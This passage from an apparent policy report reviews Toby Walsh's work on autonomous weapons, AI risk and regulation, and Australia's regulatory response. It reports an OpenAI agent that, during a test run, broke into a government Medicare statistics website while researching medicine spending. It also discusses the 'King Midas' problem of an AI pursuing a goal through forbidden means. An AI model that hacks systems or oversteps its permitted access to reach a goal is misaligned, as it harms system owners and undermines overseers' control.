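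Votes in the UN General Assembly look much better for the campaign. The United States supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, while China, Israel and Iran abstained (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). The second resolution provided for talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In the third, states asked the Geneva group to finish its text with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly then confirmed each committee vote. The totals are in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* for the first two years and in the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), for the third.

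| Year | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

None of these was a vote for a ban. A government could support more talks while opposing a binding treaty, as the United States did in 2023. The figure of about 100 countries in Geneva is therefore a better measure of support for binding rules.

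### How much of this is due to Walsh?

According to the KAIST letter, 22 countries supported a ban in early 2018. In 2026, about a hundred wanted binding rules, though not all of them wanted a ban. The increase is large, but it is hard to attribute much of it to Walsh. Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution with a group of other states, the Netherlands chaired the expert group, and the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and the pope all called for binding rules. Walsh's distinctive contribution was to help show, early on, that many people who build AI objected to autonomous weapons. That probably made the campaign harder to dismiss as uninformed, though there is no good way to measure how many governments it influenced.

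Australia is a better test because Walsh had organised a letter to its prime minister, and the results there were poor. In August 2018, nine months after the letter, Australia was one of a handful of states in Geneva that opposed starting treaty negotiations. In 2023 it joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. The articles would rule out weapons that can't comply with that law, but fall well short of the ban the researchers had asked Australia to support.

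## What does Walsh say about the risks of AI and how to regulate it?

Walsh expects machines to become smarter than people, probably within a lifetime, though he has long doubted that this will happen through a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence. During the fellowship, his books shifted from everyday harms to human extinction, but his forecasts seem to have changed much less than that shift suggests.

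### Doubts about a runaway

Walsh's article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, first posted in 2016, gives several reasons why a *singularity* might not happen. Some writers on AI expect one to occur when machines become good enough at AI research to design better machines, which design better ones still, until people can no longer follow or control the process. Walsh argued that machines might still pass human level, but gradually and with a lot of human effort.

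One of his reasons is that faster chips alone don't make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thought much faster would still be a dog and wouldn't play chess. Another is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving. He also pointed to diminishing returns. Suppose a system's first improvement adds half of its original ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Its ability is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds twice the original.

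This shows only that self-improvement need not explode. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, yet their sum grows without limit. Even if improvement does level off, it could do so far above human ability. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns fall, which is a question for experiments.

In *2062: The World that AI Made* (2018), Walsh used 2062 as the date by which machines might match people. He took the date from his 2017 survey of about 300 researchers in AI and robotics. Experts have since brought their estimates forward. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047.

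### From bad behaviour to extinction

*Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), the first of Walsh's four books since the award, is mostly about systems that already exist, such as biased algorithms, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Walsh argues that machines can't be held accountable as people can, so responsibility has to stay with humans. *Faking It* (2023), which followed the arrival of ChatGPT, is about deception and describes AI as imitating human intelligence without sharing it. People disagree about how much chatbots understand, but deception, such as using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, does the same harm either way.

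*The Shortest History of AI* (2025) is calmer. In a critical review, *A worse world* (Australian Book Review, 2025), André Dao says the book begins and ends with "a sermon against panic". In the book, Walsh concedes that children will inherit a worse world, partly because of AI, and that the next couple of decades will be hard. But he is sure that AI will eventually match human intelligence and that the result will be good for humanity. Dao calls this a faith. At the Sydney Writers' Festival, Walsh called AI "perhaps the next step in our evolution", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*.

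Walsh's *God AI*, published in Australia in September 2026, is about what happens if machines outsmart people. The bookseller Harry Hartog lists chapters on superintelligence, the singularity, existential risk, extinction and the limits of AI. In a review for The Point, Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, writes that Walsh gives several reasons why human-level or greater intelligence might be out of reach for machines but expects it anyway, probably within this lifetime.

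The book uses two analogies that support opposite conclusions about whether people can build machines smarter than themselves. Bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody expects them to build something smarter than a bee, so people may not be able to do the equivalent. The other analogy is with the brain, which is three pounds of fat that runs on about as much energy as a dim light bulb. If it can think, silicon might too. The second argument is better because people, unlike bees, do research and have already built machines that beat them at chess.

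One risk is what Walsh calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from the book, Walsh (2026) applies the story to an advanced AI given a badly thought-out instruction. The AI could cause disaster without hating anybody, by pursuing what someone asked for through means that person would have ruled out if they had thought of them. A notice for one of his talks, The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026), raises a slower danger, that people will hand over so much of their thinking that they make themselves obsolete.

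Walsh also argues that AI's boosters overrate intelligence and neglect power. People already live with corporations, which are more capable than any individual. Apple, for example, can make an iPhone, which no single person could do from scratch. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because corporations depend on staff who can refuse orders and are subject to courts that can enforce judgments against them, while a superintelligent machine might have neither constraint.

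The book does not clearly revise Walsh's earlier position on timing. A child born in 2026 would be 36 in 2062, so "within this lifetime" fits his old forecast as well as a much shorter one. His interest in limits also dates back to 2016. However, he now gives more attention to catastrophe. In 2025 he argued against panic, and a year later he explained why people are right to worry about extinction. These positions are compatible, since someone can think a disaster fairly unlikely and still think it deserves a book. In NetGalley's *God AI* (2026), the publisher of the American edition presents extinction and a great boon to humanity as equally real possibilities, and says the boon depends on proper regulation.

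### Does he worry about the right things?

The later chapters of Walsh's *God AI* cover automated killing in war, lost jobs and the surveillance of democratic activists, none of which requires a machine as smart as a person. This partly answers a common objection to such books, that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Browne worries instead that talk of present harms will distract from the larger threat. He praises Walsh for giving due attention to data centres' use of water and electricity without losing sight of that threat.

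But Browne thinks the longest chapter, on existential risk, is the weakest. In it, Walsh concentrates on threats that could kill everyone, such as cobalt bombs and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and so passes over wars and famines that could kill billions. Walsh himself calls the lessons of past extinctions "disappointingly modest".

Browne also objects to how Walsh treats other people who fear extinction. The book links that fear to ideologies popular in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism and longtermism, and sums up their followers as "white male geeks". Browne points out that this doesn't explain why their fears are wrong if Walsh's are credible. The criticism is fair, because who holds a belief is poor evidence of whether it is true.

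In 2023 many AI researchers took sides through two open letters. The first, in March, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The second, in May, was a one-sentence statement that governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No reliable record has been found of whether Walsh signed either letter, or of his reasons.

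### What he wants governments to do

Walsh made his most specific proposal, a "Turing red flag law", in 2016, before the fellowship. It is named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing and a Victorian rule that someone had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Designers would have to make sure that people were unlikely to mistake an AI system for a human, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar duty for chatbots. Such a law would deal with law-abiding companies that let customers think they are talking to a person, but it would do much less about fraudsters, who already break the law.

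He also chaired the expert group behind a 2019 report on AI for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which recommended an independently led national AI body to bring together skills and develop ethical frameworks. This body would have been quite different from a regulator that can fine companies.

Walsh doesn't want people to avoid AI. In *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, a Walsroder Zeitung interview given at an AI conference in Bremen, he said that he uses AI to work through the scientific literature and to help with proofs, and that researchers who don't use it won't be competitive. But he won't let it write his speeches, because "writing is thinking".

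The ARC was promised policy recommendations as well as tools, but no written submission from Walsh to the 2026 parliamentary inquiry has been found. His detailed views on some current questions are therefore unclear, including how to protect children from chatbots and how much public money should go into AI.

### OpenAI before parliament

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had accessed patients' personal details. The government did not learn of the breach until September.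 The Queenslander's *Experts urge regulation as AI hack sounds alarm* (2026) described the agent as the first known to have hacked a government website.

The case looks like a small version of the King Midas problem, with a harmless goal and unacceptable means. In *We don't need to panic about AI*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) instead compares the reaction with the 1960s, when "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse. When a telephone network fails today, people blame the company that runs it, and he thinks they should do the same here. Walsh made a similar point about responsibility in *Machines Behaving Badly*. This is good advice about whom to blame, but it doesn't settle whether companies can control what they build. If they can't, holding them liable afterwards would be of little help in a case with more serious consequences.

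Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, decided to skip a hearing of Parliament's joint committee on AI, though Anthropic asked for another date (Stan, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told the hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI also admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

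In an opinion piece in the Guardian on 7 October, Walsh called it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. A week later, Darcie Newland also questioned the session's value, asking in the subtitle of The Point's *AI Select Committee* whether it had been scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch".

On 21 October Walsh appeared before the same committee, and its deputy chair, the Tasmanian senator Jonathon Duniam, raised the article. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not given the committee the tough questions he thought it should have asked, and described the exchange as awkward bickering. This report does not include Walsh's answer because no public transcript has been found.

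Duniam had a point, since questions are more useful before a hearing than after it. But preparing for a witness is the committee's job, and an academic has no duty to help with that before criticising the committee in a newspaper. The criticism could still have been useful after the hearing, because Australian committees can send witnesses further questions in writing.

### Where Australian regulation stands

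Australia has no law in force specifically for the most advanced AI models. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs or welfare. The next year the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated in an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade. It urged the government to pause the rules and first look for gaps in existing law. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

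In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national framework covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy (SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call from inside*, 2026). The Medicare breach then put safety at the centre. On 10 November, less than three weeks after Walsh's appearance, Albanese announced binding duties for "frontier" companies, meaning the developers of the most advanced models. They would have to:

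- allow independent evaluation of their models
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- tell the government quickly about incidents.

White also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of the companies' safety frameworks in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties and that the government's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find skilled people to do this.

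Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government had also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it commissioned in September. One was to consider reforming the criminal law. The reviewers suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid the problem that a program has no criminal intent and its makers may not have known what it was doing. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

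None of this is law yet, and on the day of the announcement the government had set no date for introducing a bill (EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). Mills (2026) expects legislation in early 2027, although the article's title, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, suggests it has already passed.

The Productivity Commission's objection applies less strongly to these duties than to the 2024 proposal, which could have affected businesses across the economy. The new duties would fall on a small number of developers, most of them overseas. Australia could still be worse off if those companies released their models there late or not at all, though the government argues that the rules will build trust and attract investment.

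The duties would also do little about how a welfare agency or an employer uses AI, which is where the aims of Walsh's grant matter most, because they apply to developers. Separate privacy rules that start on 10 December 2026 address these uses more directly. They require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. A rejected job applicant could learn from such a policy that a computer was involved, but not why they were rejected.
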